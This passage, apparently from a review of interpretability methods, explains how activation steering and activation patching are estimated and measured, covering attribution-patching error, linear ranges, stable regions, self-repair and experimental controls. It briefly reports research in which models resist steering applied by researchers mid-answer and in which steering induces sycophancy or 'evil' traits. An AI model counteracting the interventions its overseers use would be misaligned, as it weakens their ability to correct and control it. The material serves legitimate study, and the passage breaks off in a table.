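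Small errors in single layers can still add up. Skifstad and colleagues derived a bound on how far a steered run departs from its linear forecast. Each layer contributes an error that grows with the square of the deviation at that layer, and later layers amplify or shrink that error. The forecast should therefore be most reliable for small edits in late layers.

### Where the estimate works

First-order estimates can predict fairly well which words an edit will favour. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* examines 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. It assigns each word a vector that predicts, to first order and averaged over contexts, how an edit changes that word's score. In 18 of the models, adding a word's vector about halfway through the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the words. In the exception,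 Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of the words at that depth, but for 98.7% when the vector was added 73% of the way through.

The vectors also predicted side effects on the other words. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 after shuffling the words. A rank correlation measures only whether the order matches, so the predicted sizes could still be wrong.

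*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests 14 directions that range from the weights of a probe to the difference-of-means vector. It assumes that behaviour responds only to the part of an edit that lies along the difference of means, so a direction's effect should be proportional to its strength times its cosine with that vector. When the strengths were set so that every direction caused the same amount of side effect, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 in six cases. The probe weights steered weakly because their cosine with the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed just 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength. The method needs one measured steering effect to set the scale, so it can predict how directions compare but not the strength at which the output flips.

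### Attribution patching

The same approximation saves time in patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component tested, and a large model has thousands of attention heads and far more neurons. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. If M is the output measure and δ is the change a patch would make, the estimated effect is ∇M · δ. Setting M = m and δ = αv gives the estimate of how far steering moves the margin.

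Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error with a second-order Taylor expansion:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, and the remainder grows with the cube of the patch's size. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

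The error came mainly from the way later layers responded to the patch, rather than from the patched neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that neuron's own curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

They then calculated the second-order term directly, either once for the whole patch or in five smaller steps. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct token. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must work out which of two people receives something, and the patches come from prompts with the names swapped. In the factual task, the patches come from prompts with one token replaced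 at random.

| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction worked well on names in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual prompts, even five steps left most of the error.

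Errors of this size can hide important components. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect 4.4-fold and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend for flagging a component. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

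In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors in attribution patching follow patterns. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Within one prompt, many errors had the same sign, so the researchers could exactly patch a small sample of components and use the median error to correct the other estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. A component's error also tended to recur across prompts. Corrections learned on earlier factual prompts cut the error in a component's estimated average effect by 75% to 79%.

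In some models, attribution patching fails to estimate the effects that activation patching measures. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of these models, π0.5, the estimated and measured effects were not significantly correlated (r = 0.089). Changes to directional words had the largest positive estimated effect of any change tested, but their measured effect was negative.

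### How far the linear range extends

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, proposes a way to calculate how strong an edit can be before the linear approximation fails. The calculation uses the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Along a steering direction, let a be the slope of the loss at α = 0, b its second derivative and c its third. Then

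change in loss ≈ aα + ½bα² + ⅙cα³

The linear term dominates as long as the other two are small beside it. If τ is the largest acceptable ratio, the limit is the α at which

½|b|α + ⅙|c|α² = τ|a|

and solving this quadratic equation gives

α = (−3|b| + √(9b² + 24τ|a||c|)) / (2|c|)

For example, with a = 1, b = 2, c = 6 and the post's default tolerance of τ = 0.5, the linear range ends at α ≈ 0.37. The formula ignores terms beyond the cubic one, so it doesn't guarantee that the real model is close to linear within that range.

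The post tests the formula on three Qwen 2.5 models, Gemma 2-2B, two Pythia models and two Mamba models, which are not transformers. Each model's test used 120 inputs and seven methods of finding directions, with random directions for comparison. Predicted and measured radii correlated at 0.49 to 0.80 on the examples where both could be resolved.

Common steering strengths were often outside the linear range. At α = 1, between 52% and 100% of inputs failed the linearity test across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a median of 92%. A summary covering all eight models gave a range of 39% to 100% and a median of 89%. At the same strength, attribution patching captured only 23% to 47% of the true effect in three model families.

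These figures don't measure how often the flipping estimate fails, because the loss is a curved function of the logits, so a linear estimate of the loss can be wrong even when the flipping estimate is right. In the example with options A and B, without the extra neuron, suppose A is the correct token. At α = 1, the margin has fallen from 2 to −1, exactly as its gradient predicts. The loss has risen from 0.13 to 1.31, but its gradient predicts a rise of only 0.36, about 30% of the actual change. Some of the post's failures could be like this one, where the flipping estimate is still accurate.

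The radius was also a poor guide to the best strength for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The standard method in that test, which pushes the state along ten directions at a fixed strength, removed the knowledge and kept general ability above the required minimum. When the calculated radius replaced the fixed strength, the model forgot less and its general ability fell below the minimum, at every tolerance tried. The fixed strength was between 3.1 and 53.7 times the radius, depending on the tolerance, so an edit can work well far outside the range where its effect is proportional to its strength.

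Results were better for steering towards the traits "evil", "sycophancy" and "hallucination". With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, an adaptive strength based on the radius beat the strongest fixed one on both effect and coherence for 37 of 45 prompts. With a small Mistral model as judge, it did so for 21, so the advantage depends heavily on the judge model.

### Predicting which prompt rewrites cause errors

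Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the first-order boundary in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They used 500 multiple-choice questions and six rewrites of each, such as one with an added red herring. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but answered 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions incorrectly.

A rewrite changes the last token's hidden state by some δ. For each wrong option j, Hu and colleagues computed the gradient of its margin mⱼ halfway through the model, and then the ratio

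(−∇mⱼ · δ) / mⱼ

A ratio above 1 predicts that option j overtakes the correct answer. The risk score was the largest ratio among the wrong options. Its AUROC, the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random success, was 0.683, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The margin on the original question alone predicted failures much better, with an AUROC of 0.869. Hardly any ratio exceeded 1, so predicting failure only above 1 would have missed almost all the failures.

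The risk score already contains the margin, and if the numerators were all equal, it would rank the questions as the margin does. The estimated effect of the rewrite therefore made the forecast worse. Hu and colleagues reached 0.907 by combining the margin with the size of δ and the factor by which δ grew between the middle and final layers. That growth factor comes from the rewritten run itself, so the middle layer alone is not enough to compute it.

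Hu and colleagues stress that the result counts against one particular approximation. The score used only the last position, but a rewrite changes the hidden states at many positions, and later layers can bring in those changes through attention. In a further experiment, they copied the changed state into the original run and added up the gradients along the whole path from the old state to the new one. This described the effect of the patch better than a single gradient did, but an even larger gap remained between the patch and the full rewrite. Steering at one position avoids the problem of missing positions because the edit is the only change.

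### How probabilities respond to increasing strength

A gradient at α = 0 describes the response only near that point. To describe the whole curve, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a model simple enough to solve. It has one hidden state for each context and one output vector for each token, with no later layers and no normalisation. Each token and each context belongs to one concept. Token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a_z and all other contexts with a lower probability b_z. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

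Perfect learning means that the logit of z in any context equals log p(z | context), plus a constant shared by all tokens. Steering with a difference-of-means vector therefore changes the logit of z at the rate

s_z = average of log p(z | context) over positive contexts − the same average over negative contexts

again up to a shared constant. For a token of the target concept, this slope is log(a_z / b_z). A token with a probability of 20% after contexts of its own concept and 5% after others has a slope of log 4, or about 1.4. For all other tokens, the slope is zero or negative.

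These slopes set the order in which tokens rise and fall. Tokens outside the target concept have the lowest slopes, so they peak first. Most target tokens also fall eventually, as the one with the steepest slope takes probability from them. The probability of the whole concept still keeps rising, along an S-shaped curve. This is because its log-odds increase at a rate equal to the average slope of the target tokens minus the average slope of the others, and this difference is always positive.

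The cost to general prediction starts small and grows with the square of α. It has no linear term because the unsteered model already matches the data, so a tiny change in either direction makes almost no difference to its average loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the rise in loss is approximately

½ α² × (average variance of the slopes, with tokens weighted by their probabilities)

In a real transformer, the prompt stops influencing the output at very large steering strengths, even when more layers follow the edit. Each later block normalises its input, so the amount it adds stays bounded while the steering term αv grows with α.

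The researchers tested the theory on eleven language models and twelve concepts. To measure concept probability, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength α and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. Most curves of concept probability against strength were S-shaped. In some cases, punctuation such as a dash or full stop became the most probable token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated. The loss on a million tokens of web text had the predicted U shape around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large strengths.

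The theory predicts that the tokens to which it assigns the most extreme slopes will dominate at large α. This held for steering at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers. The simplified model omits the layers between an intermediate edit and the output.

### Steering as a change in prior belief

Bigelow and colleagues reached a similar S-shaped curve from Bayesian statistics. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a personality that it should adopt. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior odds. If the prompt contains N examples of the behaviour,

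log-odds of the behaviour = aα + b + dNᵏ

where the exponent k, below 1, means that each further example adds less than the one before. Researchers fit all four constants to measured behaviour.

The two influences add up, so steering reduces the number of examples needed. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when

N > (−(aα + b) / d)^(1/k)

If, for example, a = 2, b = −6, d = 1 and k = 0.5, the threshold is 36 examples without steering, 16 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 2. Bigelow and colleagues predicted such thresholds in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a correlation of 0.97 on five sets of questions about personality and beliefs. A small increase in steering can therefore flip the model's output on a prompt close to its threshold but hardly change it on a prompt with far fewer examples.

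In both theories, the log-odds change with α at a rate that doesn't depend on the prompt. The gradient in a real transformer does depend on the prompt, which may be why Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted averages over many questions better than individual responses. Their account covers two competing concepts and doesn't describe the rise and fall in the probabilities of single tokens. It also fails at large steering strengths, where the steered states no longer resemble any that the model normally produces. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

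### Angle and norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction of a hidden state and its length, or norm. Let r be the original norm, v̂ a steering direction of length 1, and c the cosine of the angle between them. After the addition of αv̂,

new norm = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine = (rc + α) / new norm

For a state of norm 10 that starts at right angles to v̂, these are:

| α | New norm | New cosine |
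|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 41.2 | 0.97 |

The effect of steering levels off as the strength α increases because later blocks read a normalised state. This happens even if everything after the normalisation is linear. Suppose the original state has norm 10 and is perpendicular to the steering direction. Adding 10 units along that direction raises the cosine between the state and the direction by 0.71, and the next 10 units add only 0.19. The same α also turns a state with a larger norm less. If the original norm is 20, adding 10 units gives a cosine of 0.45.

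Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the change in the hidden state's direction or the change in its norm matters. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes that used only the direction did almost as well as those that used the full state, while probes that used only the norm were close to chance.

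They then steered with the two quantities set separately:

new state = βr(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here γ is the desired cosine, β scales the norm, and u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to v̂. Changing β had little effect on the target behaviour, but it did affect perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. At γ = 0.7, perplexity was lowest in every test when the norm was 20% above the original. Larger norms reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8.

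Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state can hold more information about the context. The formula makes this plausible. At γ = 0.7, the part of the state at right angles to v̂ has about 71% of the original norm when β = 1 and 86% when β = 1.2. But the perplexity results don't establish this explanation. A longer state also reduces the relative weight of everything that later layers add, which could affect perplexity too.

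### Stable regions

The accounts above all have the output respond gradually at first. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a different pattern near the start of the network. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". In the first prompt's run, they replaced the last token's state after layer 1 with a blend,

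h + α(h′ − h)

and increased α from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, the final hidden state barely changed at first, then jumped somewhere in the middle and barely changed again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top tokens followed the same course. For similar prompts, the change was close to proportional.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models responded almost linearly. Hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off during a blend that crossed only one visible boundary, so the boundaries are not simply the thresholds of individual neurons. Most model families behaved this way, but Gemma was an exception. In Qwen2-1.5B, the jump was smoother after layer 7 than after layer 1.

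Inside a stable region, the gradient is nearly zero and the flipping estimate can be wildly wrong. Suppose the margin follows

m(α) = 2 − 4 / (1 + exp(−20(α − 0.5)))

The curve stays near 2, falls steeply around α = 0.5, where the flip occurs, and ends near −2. Its slope at α = 0 is only −0.0036, so a first-order estimate puts the flip at about α = 550. Flat regions would also explain why Hu and colleagues found hardly any predicted crossings among real failures, although they did not test this.

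Three things may explain why the linear account has had successes despite stable regions. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, where the only comparison of depths suggests that outputs change more smoothly. Difference-of-means vectors and averaged gradients combine many prompts, so a flat spot around any one state matters less. A vector can also rank words or directions correctly even if the size of its effect changes abruptly with strength. For a single prompt and an early layer, testing several values of α is much safer than relying on the gradient at zero.

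### Self-repair and resistance to steering

Later layers can also work against an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer was ablated, another changed its output in a way that partly made up for the loss. Late feed-forward layers normally lowered the score of the most probable token. Both effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have taught it to compensate.

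*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in Pythia-1B after removing individual attention heads, using a million tokens of text. Many heads showed some repair, but it was incomplete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which are followed only by the final normalisation and not by another attention or feed-forward block. If removing a head's output makes the state vector shorter, the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything else.

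The first-order estimate can stay accurate despite self-repair, because the gradient is computed through all the later layers and so includes any compensation that grows in proportion to the edit. It misses compensation that begins only past some threshold, like that of the neuron with c = 1.5, which kept B from ever overtaking A. An estimate that applies the output weights directly to an early edit misses both kinds.

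Resistance can also develop during an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. Their steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of often interpretable features. In one case, with the steering on throughout, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

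Models rarely recovered from steering while answering. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered trials and improved it in 3.8%, while four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. Recoveries were most common at intermediate strengths; weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text incoherent.

The text already written explains much of this behaviour. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. A model can therefore restart without detecting the steering internally. After a restart, relevant text in the context explained only about half of the improvement in the steered model's answer. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the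 rate of restarts by a quarter, so these features contribute too.

Apart from curvature, the flipping estimate is also limited because it covers only one token. If that token starts a tool call, the software may run the call immediately, but in a long answer, later tokens can still change the outcome.

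## How is the effect of a patch measured?

Gradient-based methods estimate a patch's effect with less computing time, but measuring the effect directly requires running the patched model. That measurement still depends on which prompts researchers pair, which run supplies the activations and how they score the output, so different choices can make the same patch look decisive or irrelevant.

### Running a patching experiment

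Heimersheim and Nanda's clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A corrupted prompt changes the information under study, here by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher copies one saved activation from one run into the other, in this case from the clean run into the corrupted run, and compares the patched run's logits with those of both unpatched runs. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that their positions correspond, and the model must answer both as expected.

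Two checks catch programming errors. First, running the patching code without replacing anything must give exactly the unpatched output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports this check. Second, replacing the hidden states at every position of one layer with those from the clean run must reproduce the clean output exactly, because later layers receive no other input that differs between the prompts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this for aligned prompts of equal length.

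### Patching in both directions

The experiment above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. It tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean value was necessary to keep the answer. The two can give different results. Suppose the answer depends on components A and B:

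| How the answer depends on A and B | Denoise only A | Noise only A |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Answer stays wrong | Answer breaks |
| Either is enough | Answer recovers | Answer survives |

Denoising one component at a time misses the effect of two components when the answer needs both, and noising one at a time misses it when either is enough. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of the second case for a simplified model. If several components each carry enough information to flip a decision, patching any one of them can flip it even though removing any one does not.

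Denoising and noising can also give different results in trained networks. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) swapped the images of galaxies and patched one block at a time. The two methods gave consistent results for block 1 but not for later blocks, where noising removed at most 3.6% of the gap in predictive accuracy between the clean and corrupted runs.

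A denoised activation also includes the effects of earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved value already includes the head's contribution. Denoising the head alone has no effect, but both components can be found by noising.

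A successful patch shows that a component is sufficient for the measured effect, but not that it is the only mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other components may be equally sufficient.

Some patching experiments use a pair of prompts in which neither is a corrupted version of the other. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) pairs a prompt that leads to a short-term choice with one that leads to a long-term choice. Noising one choice is then the same operation as denoising the other, so the paper denoises in both directions and analyses each separately.

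### Logit difference, recovered fraction, probability and flip rate

In the example with John and Mary, the logit difference is

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The recovered fraction compares the shift caused by the patch with the full gap between the two runs:

R = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean logit difference. Researchers also measure the change in the probability of "Mary" and the flip rate, which is the share of prompts on which the patch changes the top token.

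Suppose the corrupted run selects "John" by a margin m and the clean run selects "Mary" by a margin c. "Mary" overtakes "John" when R exceeds m / (m + c). This threshold is 0.5 if the margins are equal, but it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The table shows two extreme cases, ignoring all other tokens.

| | LD corrupted, patched, clean | Recovered fraction | Probability of "Mary" before and after the patch | Top token after the patch |
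|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | −9, −1, 1 | 80% | 0.01%, 27% | "John" (no flip) |
| Near-tie | −0.1, 0.1, 4.9 | 4% | 48%, 52% | "Mary" (flip) |

The patch in the first row closes most of the gap but doesn't change the answer, while the shift in the second row is 40 times smaller and does change it.

Probability exaggerates changes near even odds. Raising the logit difference from −7 to −5 adds about half a percentage point to the probability of "Mary", while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 46 points. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, which makes their contributions to the logits roughly additive.

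The logit difference can still mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may push the two names' logits towards the same value. In the wide-margin case, this would raise LD from −9 to 0 and count as a 90% recovery, although the patch carried no information about Mary. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem.

The researcher must also choose the right answers to compare. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. They patched activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a corrupted prompt with 3 and 10. A successful patch made the model answer 3, not 60, because it transferred the position of the larger number rather than its value. A score based on the logit of "60" would have missed this effect, so they compared the answers 3 and 10 instead.

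When there are many possible answers, the original has no single alternative to be compared with, so *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of nine alternatives from the original answer's logit. The average can hide one strong alternative. If the original has a logit of 5, one alternative has 6 and the other eight have 0, the score is well above zero even though the alternative with 6 is the top token. The paper also reports how often the top token changes.

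Averaging recovered fractions is also a problem because a tiny gap in the denominator can produce a huge ratio. A shift of 0.2 counts as 200% when the gap is 0.1. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) instead divides the average shift by the average gap, which keeps every pair.

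### Recovery above 100%

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found recovery of about 1 or more at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B and concluded that the patch was faulty. It is reasonable to suspect the patch when even the first layer shows full recovery, but recovery can sometimes legitimately exceed 1, which the paper assumes is impossible.

Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one part has a recovered fraction of 1.4 and the rest has −0.4, the whole has 1. Methods that search for the part with the largest effect tend to select parts with fractions above 1, so a higher score isn't necessarily better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the full state at the same place for comparison. Flip rates can hide the excess, because if the full patch already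 flips every prompt, a part that overshoots also scores 100%.

### How the corruption changes the result

As with the Colosseum prompts, the choice of corruption determines which property patching can locate. Replacing John and Mary with Alice and Bob throughout shows where the model represents the names. Changing only the second "John" to "Alice" tests whether a component depends on a name being repeated. In multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the symbol of the correct answer or its content, to separate how the model chooses an answer from how it finds that answer's label.

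An older method adds random noise to the embeddings of key tokens instead of replacing the words. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda tested how much such findings depend on the choice of method.

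One experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. When the subject was corrupted with noise, the effect of restoring the layers peaked clearly around layer 16. When the subject was instead replaced with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak nearly vanished. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

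The metric also changed which tokens looked important. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token mattered most when the metric was probability and the prompt's subject was replaced with a similar one, but it mattered less than the middle tokens when the metric was logit difference and noise was used instead of a replacement subject.

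Noise may distort the results because it puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use. In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads copy the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention. When the names were swapped, they attended just as strongly to the new correct name, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%.

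Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. After the swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 3%, so a patch could lower it by at most three points. One head known to oppose the correct name therefore showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability. Zhang and Nanda recommended using similar replacement words and measuring the logit difference, and both are still sensible defaults.

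### Exploring and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploration, when researchers patch components one at a time to find candidates. Suppose five components each raise the logit difference by 2, together taking it from −9 to 1. No single patch flips the answer, so a flip rate would score all five zero. If the researcher added the patches one after another, a flip rate would credit only the last, while the logit difference would credit all five equally.

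Discrete metrics are useful for confirming a proposed circuit by patching many components together. Researchers can corrupt all activations outside the circuit and check whether the model still answers correctly. Hindupur and colleagues used both kinds of metric. They used recovery to find the attention head that copied the first number, then measured how often patching along particular directions produced the expected answer.

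More recent work adds that an average effect should be reported with a measure of its stability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact patching effects for the connections in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

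Méloux and colleagues also redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, with repeats allowed, and rebuilt the circuit each time using gradient-based estimates. On average, two circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They suggest at least 100 redraws and, tentatively, an average overlap above 80% before calling a circuit stable. Part of the instability comes from the gradient-based estimates, so circuits found by exact patching may be more stable. They also found that the circuit changed with the amount of noise, and recommend testing several noise levels.

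### What to compare a flip rate with

When a model's top two answers are nearly tied, rounding errors can flip the result without any deliberate edit. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of serving shortcuts that should leave a model's answers unchanged, the 10% of answers with the smallest margins accounted for 70% of the flips. An experiment on small margins therefore needs a baseline, such as the flip rate between two unedited runs under the same conditions as the patched runs.

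It also matters whether a flip breaks a correct answer or repairs a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a patch breaks 9 correct answers and repairs 9 wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 90%, although 18 answers have changed. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports the rates of broken and repaired answers separately. In this example, they would be 10% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones.

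For patches to whole components, the natural control is a random set of the same size. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines misleading cues that change the answers of Llama-3.1-8B. Patching six selected attention heads reversed 53% and 60% of these changes in two settings, while ten random sets of six heads averaged 2% and 1%. A large ratio can still reflect a small effect. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), selected neurons flipped a classifier's label for GPT-4 text 16 times as often as random ones, but the rates were only 1.23% and 0.08%.

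#### Random directions

Researchers usually compare an edit along a direction with edits along random directions of equal length. This tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. If a patch changes the state by a different δ on each prompt, the random edit must match the length of each δ.

A random direction is a fairly weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction of interest. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with three kinds of control. Some were fully random, and others were random combinations of the eight main directions in which activations vary. The rest were built from the same prompt pairs as the real vector, but with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random. The real vector shifted the logit difference by 4.2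 on average.

| Control (320 directions each) | Shift that 95% of controls stayed below | Controls that beat the real vector | Cosine with the real vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 3.8 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.1 | 4 | 25.3% |

The real vector easily beat the fully random directions, but its lead over the others was much smaller. The random-sign control is partly a copy of the vector it tests, and all four directions that beat the real vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Luo and colleagues therefore advise reporting these similarities with the result.

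They also matched the controls by their effect on unrelated text rather than by length. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the token probabilities before and after an edit. For a small edit αv,

KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the probabilities are to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, so one may disturb the model far more than the other.

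In some experiments, the choice of control makes little difference. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 for contrastive steering vectors, and gains near zero for controls matched by length or KL divergence or made by shuffling the labels. It used only 20 directions per control, so a steering vector no better than the controls would still beat all 20 by chance about once in 21 tests.

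#### Orthogonal directions

A control edit perpendicular to the steering direction v can still flip the answer. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, an edit of length 1.15 along v = (−1, 1, 1) brought B level with A. The vector (1, 0, 1) is perpendicular to v, but an edit along it also raises B's logit relative to A's and produces a tie at length 2.83. If a perpendicular control flips many answers, v is not the only direction that affects the answer.

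Shih and colleagues trained models to track a changing state and then edited a 16-dimensional subspace of one hidden state. The next step followed the edited value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on the other. When they edited random or perpendicular subspaces of the same size, this happened in about 2% of cases.

Their steering tests show why structured controls are needed as well as random ones. For one task in Qwen, the intended vector had 54% of the effect of a reference patch, and a random vector of equal length had 18%. But three other vectors, built from the same task or a different one, had 61% to 67%. In Llama, the intended vector reached 82%, and no comparison vector exceeded 9%.

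#### Held-out prompts

A researcher who tests 300 combinations of layer and position at the 5% significance level should expect about 15 to pass even if none has an effect. The best of them will appear to have an effect on the prompts used to select it. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) therefore chooses the best combination on one set of items, measures its effect on another, and repeats the split 200 times.

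Hu and colleagues tested a patch that moved one attention block's output towards its value for the original wording of the question. The first test showed no clear overall benefit, so they revised the rule for applying the patch and then tested the new rule, without further changes, on 250 new questions. The patch corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers, while moving the output the same distance in random directions corrected none in 108 attempts.

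The repairs might have come from inserting the correct answer letter. To check this, Hu and colleagues reordered the options and added a control that used directions from other questions with the same correct letter. The matched direction repaired 16 of 37 errors, the same-letter directions repaired 10 of 148, and random directions repaired none of 148. The letter alone may explain a few repairs, but not most of them. For each repair, they computed a new direction from the original wording in the current option order, so the experiment did not test whether one fixed vector would work across orders.

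## Can an edit change a decision before the output is written?

An edit can flip a model's answer by changing an internal decision or just by raising the score of one word. An internal decision here means a variable in the hidden states that is set before the output layer and that later computation depends on.

Suppose a model judges whether a behaviour is taboo or expected and answers with a letter. A variable j is −1 for taboo and +1 for expected, and a later layer combines it with the answer key in the prompt:

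logit(C) − logit(A) = 2kj + e

Here k is +1 if the key assigns A to "taboo" and C to "expected", and −1 if it assigns them the other way round. e is 0 unless an edit acts directly on the letters' scores. For a taboo behaviour, a researcher could change the judgement by setting j to +1, or push the output towards C by setting e to 4.

| Answer key | No edit | Set j to +1 | Set e to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
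| A = taboo, C = expected | −2: A, "taboo" | +2: C, "expected" | +2: C, "expected" |
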